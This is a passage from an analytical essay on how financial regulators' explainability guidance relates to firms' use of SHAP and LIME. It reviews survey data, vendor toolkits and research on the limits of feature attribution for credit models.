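The categories also changed. In 2019 the Bank and the FCA described explainability tools as going beyond input-output testing. They listed "black box" testing separately, defining it as experiments in which a developer feeds a model different data to understand its predictions. The general-purpose version of SHAP works in roughly this way, so a firm that used it could have answered under either heading.

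In both of the earlier surveys, firms relied most on comparing a model's results with a benchmark. In about half of cases in 2019 and 63% in 2022, they compared the results with those of a model that did not use machine learning. These checks count as monitoring and outcomes analysis under SR 11-7, and they do not require an explanation.

Even with these qualifications, the 2024 figures show that attribution dominated. If the percentages for SHAP and for any method are both shares of AI-using firms, as they appear to be, about four in five of the firms that used any explainability method used SHAP. More than half of firms used at least three methods. Because feature importance and SHAP are both attribution methods, a firm could use several tools and still get only one kind of explanation, so these firms were not necessarily combining tools in the way the ICO recommended.

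The Bank of England and FCA also asked firms how well they understood the AI they used. Among those that used AI or planned to, 34% claimed complete understanding and 46% only partial understanding. Roughly 34 firms therefore claimed complete understanding, while about 70 used an explainability method, so at least 35 or so had a method but didn't claim to understand their AI completely. Firms mostly attributed the gaps in their understanding to models bought from other companies, which made up a third of all uses. A customer can run SHAP on a vendor's model if the vendor lets it submit enough test cases, but it won't learn from the results how the vendor built the model or what data the vendor used.

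The surveys also relied on firms' descriptions of themselves, and the firms that responded were not a random sample. In 2022 only 42% of the firms that received the questionnaire returned it, and the Bank of England and FCA warned that the sample was skewed towards larger firms. Firms also rated 62% of their uses of AI in 2024 as low in materiality, meaning little depended on them. The published percentages for SHAP do not show whether firms used it on the models that decide who gets a loan.

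The Bank of England and FCA published the fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that the survey put AI adoption at 86%, up from 75% two years earlier.

### Toolkits and compliance

Vendors were advertising explanation software for compliance before most of the official guidance appeared. In September 2018 IBM announced a cloud service that would explain AI decisions and detect bias as a system ran. IBM said customers could retrieve the service's records for regulatory reasons, such as GDPR compliance.

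In May 2019 Microsoft released InterpretML, a free package that includes LIME and SHAP. Its introduction lists regulatory compliance among the reasons for wanting an interpretable model, alongside debugging and detecting unfairness. Microsoft also used the package to promote its own interpretable model, the explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each input and a few for pairs of inputs. A bank that downloaded InterpretML to comply with SR 11-7 could therefore have replaced its black-box model with an explainable boosting machine instead of using LIME or SHAP to explain it.

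IBM's free toolkit, AI Explainability 360, followed in August 2019. Its tutorial on credit approval gives three users different explanations. The data scientist gets an interpretable model made of rules, the loan officer sees similar past applicants, and the customer learns what would have to change for the bank to approve her. None of these is a list of attributions, although the toolkit later included LIME and SHAP.

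In November 2019, Google launched an explanation service for cloud customers, based mainly on feature attribution. Google warned in its announcement that the attributions reflect patterns the model found in the data and do not reveal fundamental relationships in the population. The ICO later gave a similar warning about correlations.

Specialist vendors targeted regulated firms more directly. H2O.ai's software labels its local explanations "reason codes", the credit industry's own term. DataRobot offers to generate a compliance document for each model automatically, and presents this as a way to deploy models faster in heavily regulated industries. Such a document could give a reviewer useful evidence, but it could also make it very easy for a firm to run the software and file the result, as the invented lender did.

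These claims are good evidence of what the companies thought would sell but weaker evidence of why customers bought the products, and they don't show that any regulator accepted the output. NIST's report on the four principles includes a standard notice that naming a commercial product does not imply endorsement.

### Did the guidance lead firms to use attribution?

Official guidance may have driven the adoption of attribution tools, because firms had to explain their models and looked for software that would produce explanations. Alternatively, data scientists may have already adopted the tools for their own purposes, and officials may have later described what they found.

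The dates suggest that three of the four documents were not what first led firms to use attribution tools. Bhatt and colleagues had finished their interviews, and IBM, Microsoft and Google had all released toolkits, before the British institutions published their final guidance in May 2020. ALTAI and NIST's draft came later still. The European guidelines of April 2019 were early enough to influence some of these companies, but they named neither LIME nor SHAP. NIST and the ICO both discussed the tools by name, so the tools' influence on their documents is easy to see. Bank of England staff had worked on such methods themselves, and by 2019 had published one working paper on Shapley regressions and another on explaining a model of mortgage defaults. Two of the researchers who later wrote to NIST on behalf of Truera co-wrote the second paper.

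SR 11-7 is different because it predates SHAP. It could not have recommended SHAP, but it could have created the demand that SHAP later met. Burt and Hall's impression that plots of variable importance were becoming standard in lenders' SR 11-7 documents supports this. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) observes that banks and their service providers relied heavily on the earlier guidance. A bank whose reviewers must approve every model has an obvious use for a tool that helps them understand something of how a black-box model works.

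British firms gave similar reasons. In 2019, 57% of those using machine learning told the Bank of England that they governed it through their existing frameworks for model risk or enterprise risk. They said explainability played an important part in their standards and governance procedures. Three quarters of respondents did not consider regulation an unjustified barrier to machine learning. Among those that felt constrained, the most common issue was model risk management, and some said it was difficult to meet requirements to explain decisions made with black boxes. These answers fit the first account, although they show pressure to explain models in general rather than to use attribution.

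The evidence for the second account is mainly about who used the tools. Engineers would have wanted to debug their models even if there had been no guidance. Belle and Papantonis attributed SHAP's popularity to unfamiliarity with other methods, a reason unrelated to regulation. Convenience probably mattered as well. Gradient boosting was the most common type of model in the 2024 survey, with 32% of all uses, and SHAP has a fast version for it. SHAP is also free and works on models a firm has already built, whereas an interpretable replacement would have to go through development and approval from scratch.

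It is also hard to argue that the documents told firms to rely on attribution alone, given the warnings in three of them. The Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that "any single test is rarely sufficient" and told banks to apply a variety of tests. The ICO's tick-box covered the incomplete picture that the tools give. Phillips and colleagues wrote that a system may be better able to meet their principles if it can generate more than one type of explanation. A firm that used only SHAP was ignoring advice in all three. The European group gave no such warning about attribution tools, but it didn't recommend them either.

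Still, firms could ignore the advice in these documents more easily than the request for an explanation. A manager can see at once whether a file contains a chart of important variables, but she needs a specialist to judge whether the chart is faithful to the model, and nobody had told the specialist what score would count as a pass. In 2022 a quarter of British respondents said that unclear regulation constrained their use of machine learning. Choosing the tool that everyone else uses is a sensible defence when the standard is unclear, which would help explain why SHAP became so common. This is an inference, since the Bank and the FCA did not ask firms why they chose it.

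The most plausible account is that model risk guidance and older laws on credit and data protection gave firms a reason to produce some explanation, and the available software largely determined what kind. Official texts then began to include explanations of that kind. The clearest example is the reference to "interpretability measures" by the OCC and the other US agencies in April 2026, more than a year after the third British survey report.

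But the survey covers British firms, and SR 11-7 is American guidance. In May 2024, six months before the third survey report, the Bank of England's supervisory arm brought in its own model risk principles for banks that calculate their capital requirements with internal models. Some firms may have adopted SHAP because of those principles or the GDPR, or years earlier for debugging.

Better evidence would have to come from inside the firms. Dated validation reports would show when attributions first appeared and whether a reviewer had asked for them. Researchers could also compare lenders with companies that use the same kinds of model but have no duty to explain them, such as online retailers forecasting demand. If both groups adopted SHAP at the same time and to the same extent, guidance probably had little effect on adoption.

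## Does a satisfied checklist item show how the model works?

The invented lender that ran SHAP on 10,000 applications could record three of the twelve items as met without doing anything else. Its attributions would be correct as averages, but a reviewer usually wants a more specific answer, such as what the model would do if this applicant earned more, or whether she would get the same reasons after the model's next update. Researchers have tested how well attributions answer such questions. The results are poor for several of them, but fairly good on whether the inputs a tool picks out have much to do with the refusal, a question that matters to American lenders.

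### What a Shapley value averages away

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, objected both to the mathematics of these explanations and to how people use them. One difficulty is choosing a value to replace an input that the software leaves out. If the software ignores the applicant's other details, it creates impossible combinations, a problem the ICO also raised in its annexe. If it uses only values that are plausible given those details, correlated inputs share credit, and the result depends on which columns are in the data.

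In the earlier model, for example, input A gets 6 and input B gets 4. If the data also contain C, an exact copy of B, and the software treats it as a third player, A gets 6.7, while B and C get 1.7 each. The model's outputs are the same as before, but B's share has fallen by more than half, and B and C together get 3.3 instead of 4. If B were a sensitive characteristic such as ethnicity, two auditors could report different figures for its influence because only one of them had included the duplicate column.

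Kumar and colleagues were also less impressed than the ICO by the Shapley value's mathematical guarantees. The Shapley value is unique partly because of the rule about adding two games together, and they saw little reason to want that rule for models that don't simply add up their inputs. If a model multiplies together independent inputs that each average zero, every input gets the same share, even when one is far larger than the rest.

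An attribution also doesn't tell people what to change. In one of their examples, the score is $2 - (x-1)^2$ and averages 0 across the population. Someone with *x* = 1 scores 2, the highest possible, so her input gets an attribution of +2. Raising *x* would lower her score, but the positive attribution might lead her to expect the opposite.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) is more severe. It proves that in some models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, an input that appears in none of the shortest rules guaranteeing the output gets a larger Shapley value than an input that does appear. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives similar examples for models with numerical outputs. An invented credit score illustrates this kind of case.

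| | Owns her home | Rents |
|---|---|---|
| Has a guarantor | 600 | 600 |
| Has no guarantor | 700 | 300 |

If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the average score is 550. An applicant who has a guarantor and owns her home scores 600, 50 above average. Adding the guarantor first raises her expected score from 550 to 600, but adding the guarantor after home ownership lowers her expected score from 650 to 600, so the two effects cancel. SHAP therefore gives the guarantor 0 points and home ownership all 50. Yet home ownership doesn't affect the score of anyone with a guarantor, so she would also have scored 600 as a tenant.

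The arithmetic behind SHAP scores is right, but the scores describe averages that few readers would think to ask about. Some of the critics want to repair the method. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) proposed a new definition of SHAP scores that avoids these flaws and a practical way to estimate the new scores.

All of these examples involve an honest developer, but a dishonest one can build a model so that attribution tools don't show a feature it relies on.

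### The impossibility theorem

A validator might want to know how a model behaves near one case, for example whether a small rise in income would increase or reduce an applicant's estimated risk. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for flexible models, a rule that relies only on SHAP values cannot be guaranteed to answer such questions better than guessing.

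The credit model with an odd bump near £40,000 shows why. Here are that model and two variants, each applied to an applicant who earns £40,000, with the five incomes as the baseline.

| Model | £20,000 | £38,000 | £40,000 | £42,000 | £60,000 | Average risk | Her attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12% | 5% | 6% | 7% | 3% | 6.6% | −0.6 |
| Reversed bump | 12% | 7% | 6% | 5% | 3% | 6.6% | −0.6 |
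| Changed at £20,000 | 8% | 5% | 6% | 7% | 3% | 5.8% | +0.2 |

A little more income raises her risk in the original model and lowers it in the model with the reversed bump, but her attribution is −0.6 in both. Changing only the risk at £20,000 makes her attribution positive, even though the model stays the same near her income.

Suppose a validator tests the hypothesis that risk rises with income near this applicant. *Specificity* is the probability that she accepts the hypothesis when it is true, and *sensitivity* is the probability that she rejects it when it is false, each taken for the least favourable model. If she sees only the −0.6, she has to treat the original and the reversed model alike. Let *p* be the probability that she rejects the hypothesis on seeing that number. She is then right about the original with probability 1 − *p* and right about the reversed model with probability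 *p*. Neither specificity nor sensitivity can exceed those figures, so

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives ½ for each, which is as good as any rule based on the attribution can guarantee.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The attribution method must be *complete*, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline average.
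- It must also be *linear*. If a model just adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's attribution must depend only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks, meet both conditions, but LIME does not.
- The input must be able to vary continuously around the case, and the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood in question.
- The type of model must be flexible enough to combine the local behaviour in question with straight-line pieces elsewhere.

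Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough, but linear models are not, and attributions describe linear models correctly. Boosted trees don't strictly meet the last condition because they produce steps instead of sloping lines, but the models in the table could just as well be made of steps.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions might work better on models trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approvals, and explained 20 cases per network. They checked whether the attributions showed which direction of change would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to an input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on tables of data, but not on images.

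They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model on many altered inputs to find out. In their example with ten inputs, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether changing an input by 5% moves the output by more than 1%. The test never raises a false alarm and catches over 90% of real effects, provided the output cannot change too abruptly. This is close to the sensitivity analysis that SR 11-7 recommended in 2011, and a bank with access to its own credit model can usually run it 20,000 times. A validator who has to establish how a model responds to income should therefore vary the income and measure the change in output, regardless of what the SHAP chart shows.

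Another response is to drop the conditions the theorem relies on. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that such axioms are often too restrictive. They define attributions for the simplest possible models first and build up from there. This may lead to better methods, but the theorem covers SHAP, the tool that most British financial firms reported using in 2024.

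### What happens when two tools disagree

A firm can also run several attribution tools and compare them. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The interviewees cared most about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. One recalled that bankruptcy contributed to a loan refusal in one explanation and counted against refusal in another.

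Krishna and colleagues then ran six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on four datasets. Two were tables, one of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each and one of 1,000 German loan applicants with twenty. For a neural network trained on the defendant data, ten of the fifteen pairs of methods ranked the features in partly reversed order in multiple cases. The methods generally disagreed more on the loan data, and they disagreed at least as much on neural networks as on logistic regression. In a test on news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. The exception was images divided into large patches, where LIME and SHAP mostly agreed.

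LIME and SHAP can disagree without either being wrong. In the original income model, LIME with a narrow neighbourhood and SHAP would give opposite results, because LIME describes the slope near the applicant and SHAP compares her with other people. But a loan officer can't know this from two lists headed "feature importance".

Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the same prediction to find out how they chose between them. When participants thought the explanations disagreed, they chose SHAP in two thirds of the cases where it was offered. Some gave reasons unrelated to the case, such as the method's theory or how recent it was. Others picked the explanation that matched their intuition, which is a risky way to check a model that may have learned something unexpected. Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements in their own work.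 Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two used a measure such as fidelity. The paper's much-quoted finding that 86% used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do refers to twelve of these 14 people.

Later comparisons have not identified a single best method. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) reports that SHAP is generally more stable than LIME. But in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), sorting numerical inputs into bands, as scorecard builders do, changed SHAP's attributions more than LIME's. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) rates both tools as unstable on bank and home-loan data. These papers measure stability in different ways, so their results don't necessarily conflict. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods, found no method that was best in all conditions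 and cautions against choosing one by reputation.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. People would then not have to choose between methods, but two methods can agree on a misleading answer.

### Correlated inputs and retraining

Lenders retrain their models as new data come in, and the reasons an explanation tool gives for a decision can then change even if the tool stays the same. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it places every feature above or below every other, with no ties. They checked the proof with the Lean proof assistant.

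Suppose income and the debt-to-income ratio carry much the same information about default. One training run may produce a model that relies more on income, and another run with a different random seed may produce an equally accurate model that relies more on the ratio. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and the ratio first for the other. A stable ranking must be the same for both models, and a complete ranking cannot leave the two features tied, so no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete.

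Caraker and colleagues found unstable feature rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. When two features are interchangeable, each ranks above the other about half the time. They propose training at least 25 models and averaging the SHAP values, which reduces reversals to below 1% but leaves interchangeable features tied.

Averaging Shapley attributions over 25 models may suit a bank that wants to know what its data support. It suits an adverse action notice less well, because American law requires the reasons to be factors that the lender actually scored, and 24 of the models did not score the applicant. The lender could solve this by basing its decisions on the average output of all 25. Shapley attributions add up across models, so their average would then describe the system that refused the applicant.

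The problem affects some inputs more than others. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared models of credit card default in Taiwan and found that the strongest and weakest variables kept similar ranks, while those in the middle changed rank more. It suggests that lenders scrutinize a highly ranked but unstable variable more closely before citing it to a customer. The fourth reason in a notice may therefore deserve more suspicion than the first.

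### The FinRegLab and Stanford tests

The best evidence in favour of attribution comes from a study of the task American lenders most need it for. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study for FinRegLab with researchers at Stanford, tested explanation tools on credit models. Seven companies took part: Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The researchers also ran their own versions of open-source tools, including LIME and SHAP. The models ranged from a logistic regression to boosted trees and a neural network with hundreds of inputs, all trained on real credit records from 2009 to 2017.

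For the part on adverse action notices, each tool had to name four features behind the refusal of each of 3,000 applicants. The researchers counted applicants as refused if a boosted-tree model put their probability of default above 10%. They measured fidelity in two ways:

- In the *nearest neighbour test*, they looked for another applicant who closely matched the refused one on the four named features. If the model would accept the neighbour, something other than those features must have mattered.
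- In the *perturbation test*, they changed the four features, as a rule in the applicant's favour, and recorded how far her predicted risk fell and whether the model would now accept her.

The results were compared with those for four features picked at random. The table gives averages for the LIME tools and for the tools that ranked features by their positive SHAP values, which raised the predicted risk.

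| Test | SHAP | LIME | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models: neighbours accepted (lower is better) | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Complex models: applicants accepted after the changes (higher is better) | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| Logistic regression: neighbours accepted | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Logistic regression: applicants accepted after the changes | 9% | 16% | 2% |

On the complex models, SHAP was clearly better than random choice, and LIME was only slightly better. The features SHAP picked also had more effect than the features most closely correlated with them, so SHAP was not just picking features correlated with the ones that mattered. LIME did much better on the logistic regression, as expected of a method that fits straight lines.

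Small decisions about how to use a tool also mattered. Some tools ranked features by the size of their SHAP values regardless of sign, and on complex models, the model accepted up to 24% of the neighbours they found. Ignoring the sign lets in features that helped the applicant, so a spotless payment record could appear among the reasons for refusing her. Two lenders could both truthfully record that they use SHAP even if one gave applicants much worse reasons.

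The study also helps explain the disagreements that Krishna and colleagues found. The tools that did well on fidelity tended to name similar features, especially once the researchers grouped related ones (such as mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late), which a notice has to do anyway.

These results do not conflict with the impossibility theorem. Blattner and colleagues asked which features mattered more than others in a particular set of credit models, while Bilodeau and colleagues asked how the output of any model of a flexible type responds to a small change in one feature.

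Some tools did well on two other tasks. They found features that accounted for much of the difference in predicted risk between demographic groups, and features that explained how a model's behaviour changed on data from a later period, which is useful for ongoing monitoring. But dropping the few features that contributed most to the difference between groups made the models noticeably less accurate without making them much fairer. Automated searches for fairer models worked better.

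Attribution was weakest as a guide to what an applicant should do. Changing the four named features usually did not get her approved, because each feature in a complex model has little effect by itself. The companies also looked for realistic ways for an applicant to get approved within a year, but complex models often required many changes or impractically large ones. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) calls this problem "reasons without recourse" and finds that standard methods often highlight features that a person cannot change, or that would make no difference if changed.

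Blattner and colleagues acknowledge that they did not know the true reasons for any refusal, so they could only compare tools with each other and with random or correlated features. The credit bureau had masked the names of some features, so they could not test how a lender turns features into phrases for the notice. They also did not assess interpretable models. Still, a lender that repeated their two tests on its own model would have much better evidence for "explanation accuracy" than a file of SHAP charts.

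### What people make of explanations

ALTAI asks organisations to survey users on whether they understand the system's decisions. Studies of data scientists suggest that too many users would answer confidently. In 2020 Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed and surveyed data scientists who were using SHAP and displays of an interpretable model. Kumar and colleagues report that many of these data scientists misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents but still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use.

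Kumar and colleagues also describe fieldwork in a corporate data science team, where managers judged a model useful purely from its list of important features, which matched their business intuition. When some features looked odd, a data scientist reminded them that models do not approach data as people do. So the managers took the expected features as confirmation and had an excuse for the unexpected ones. In another experiment that Kumar and colleagues cite, SHAP did not measurably help people tell whether a prediction was correct.

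People can sometimes tell that an explanation is poor. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), by Andrea Papenmeier and colleagues, describes the experiment on offensive tweets that the Center for Data Innovation cited to NIST. In that experiment, low-fidelity explanations could reduce trust. However, anyone can read a tweet and judge whether an explanation of it makes sense, while an applicant who is refused a loan cannot inspect the lender's model in the same way.

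Some people prefer not to see an explanation. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders who could consult an AI's predictions of default. They were more likely to override the AI's most profitable recommendation if an explanation revealed that it penalised female or non-white borrowers. But when their bonus depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. A bank could satisfy ALTAI's question about explaining decisions by putting attributions on every loan officer's screen, even if its bonus scheme encouraged staff to ignore them.

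Fewer studies have examined the people who receive decisions. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), laypeople judged written explanations of decisions such as loan refusals and medical diagnoses. Some explanations were contrastive, giving the reason for one outcome instead of another, and some were selective, giving only the main causes. People's judgements of both kinds depended on the setting and the person, even though both traits are supposed to be marks of a good explanation.

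In an online experiment on credit decisions, the UK's FCA used a more demanding measure, testing whether consumers could spot a decision based on incorrect data or faulty logic. Participants saw an overview of the data available to the algorithm, an account of which features were important, or one of two combinations. An applicant can learn from a list of important features that her card utilisation counted against her, but not that the lender recorded a balance she never had.

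### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

For Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, a journal version of which appeared in 2019, the remedy was to stop using models that need this kind of explanation. Her argument has four premises, some of which she restated in *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019):

1. A single error in a high-stakes decision can do serious harm, so habits that developers learned from online advertising or handwriting recognition are not good enough.
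2. A separate explanation cannot match a black box in every case. If it did, it could replace the black box.
3. When the variables are meaningful and the data well prepared, an interpretable model is usually about as accurate.
4. Most developers never try to build one.

She concludes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision unless no interpretable model can match it.

Few people dispute that high-stakes decisions need more care. It is also hard to deny that explanations are always incomplete, as the pair of income models with identical attributions illustrates. But an incomplete explanation can still be useful. A lender needs up to four principal reasons for each refusal, not a replica of its model, and the best tools in the FinRegLab study found features that were at least closely related to the refusals.

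The premise about accuracy matters most, because a lender would have little reason to keep a black box that was no better at predicting default. Krishna and colleagues' own results offer little support for their claim, a common one, that complex models such as deep neural networks are often more accurate. On the data about criminal defendants, logistic regression was right 84% of the time and the three more complex models 82% to 84%. On the data about German loan applicants, logistic regression was right 74% of the time and the others 69% to 75%. These datasets are small and have few features, so they can't show whether complex models are more accurate with hundreds of credit variables. The FinRegLab data would have been a better test if the researchers had included carefully built interpretable models.

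Other critics question whether people benefit from seeing inside a model. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants who saw a clear model with few features were better at predicting its outputs. But they were no better at following its predictions when they should have, and were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This is a fair warning about staff who use a model every day, but it applies less to a validator, who has time to study the model and whose job is to look for mistakes.

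Correlated inputs are a problem for interpretable models too. Caraker and colleagues show that Lasso, a common method for fitting sparse regressions, can give all the weight to one of two correlated features. Retraining may shift the weight to the other feature, so the reasons given to an applicant could change even though anyone can read the model.

Even so, an interpretable model makes the checklists much easier to answer honestly. A reviewer with a ten-line scorecard can calculate the score of any real or hypothetical applicant and see how a change in income would affect it. She does not need to measure fidelity, because the scorecard is both the explanation and the model. She still has to judge whether its rules are sensible, as SR 11-7 called for.

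### Proposals for stricter items

Organisations that keep their black-box models could at least record more about their explanations. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) proposes that makers of medical AI name their attribution method when they apply for approval, and revalidate the device if they change the method. A hospital then could not quietly replace the tool that the regulator had assessed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) offers a checklist for reporting an attribution method's assumptions, without restricting which method an organisation uses.

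*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes attaching a card to each explanation, partly to show the applicant how far she can rely on it. In its loan example, according to the card, the suggested change will work only as long as she does not open a checking account and keeps more than 100 Deutschmarks in savings. To write this, the lender has to explore how the model behaves on cases similar to hers, which a SHAP run alone would not require.
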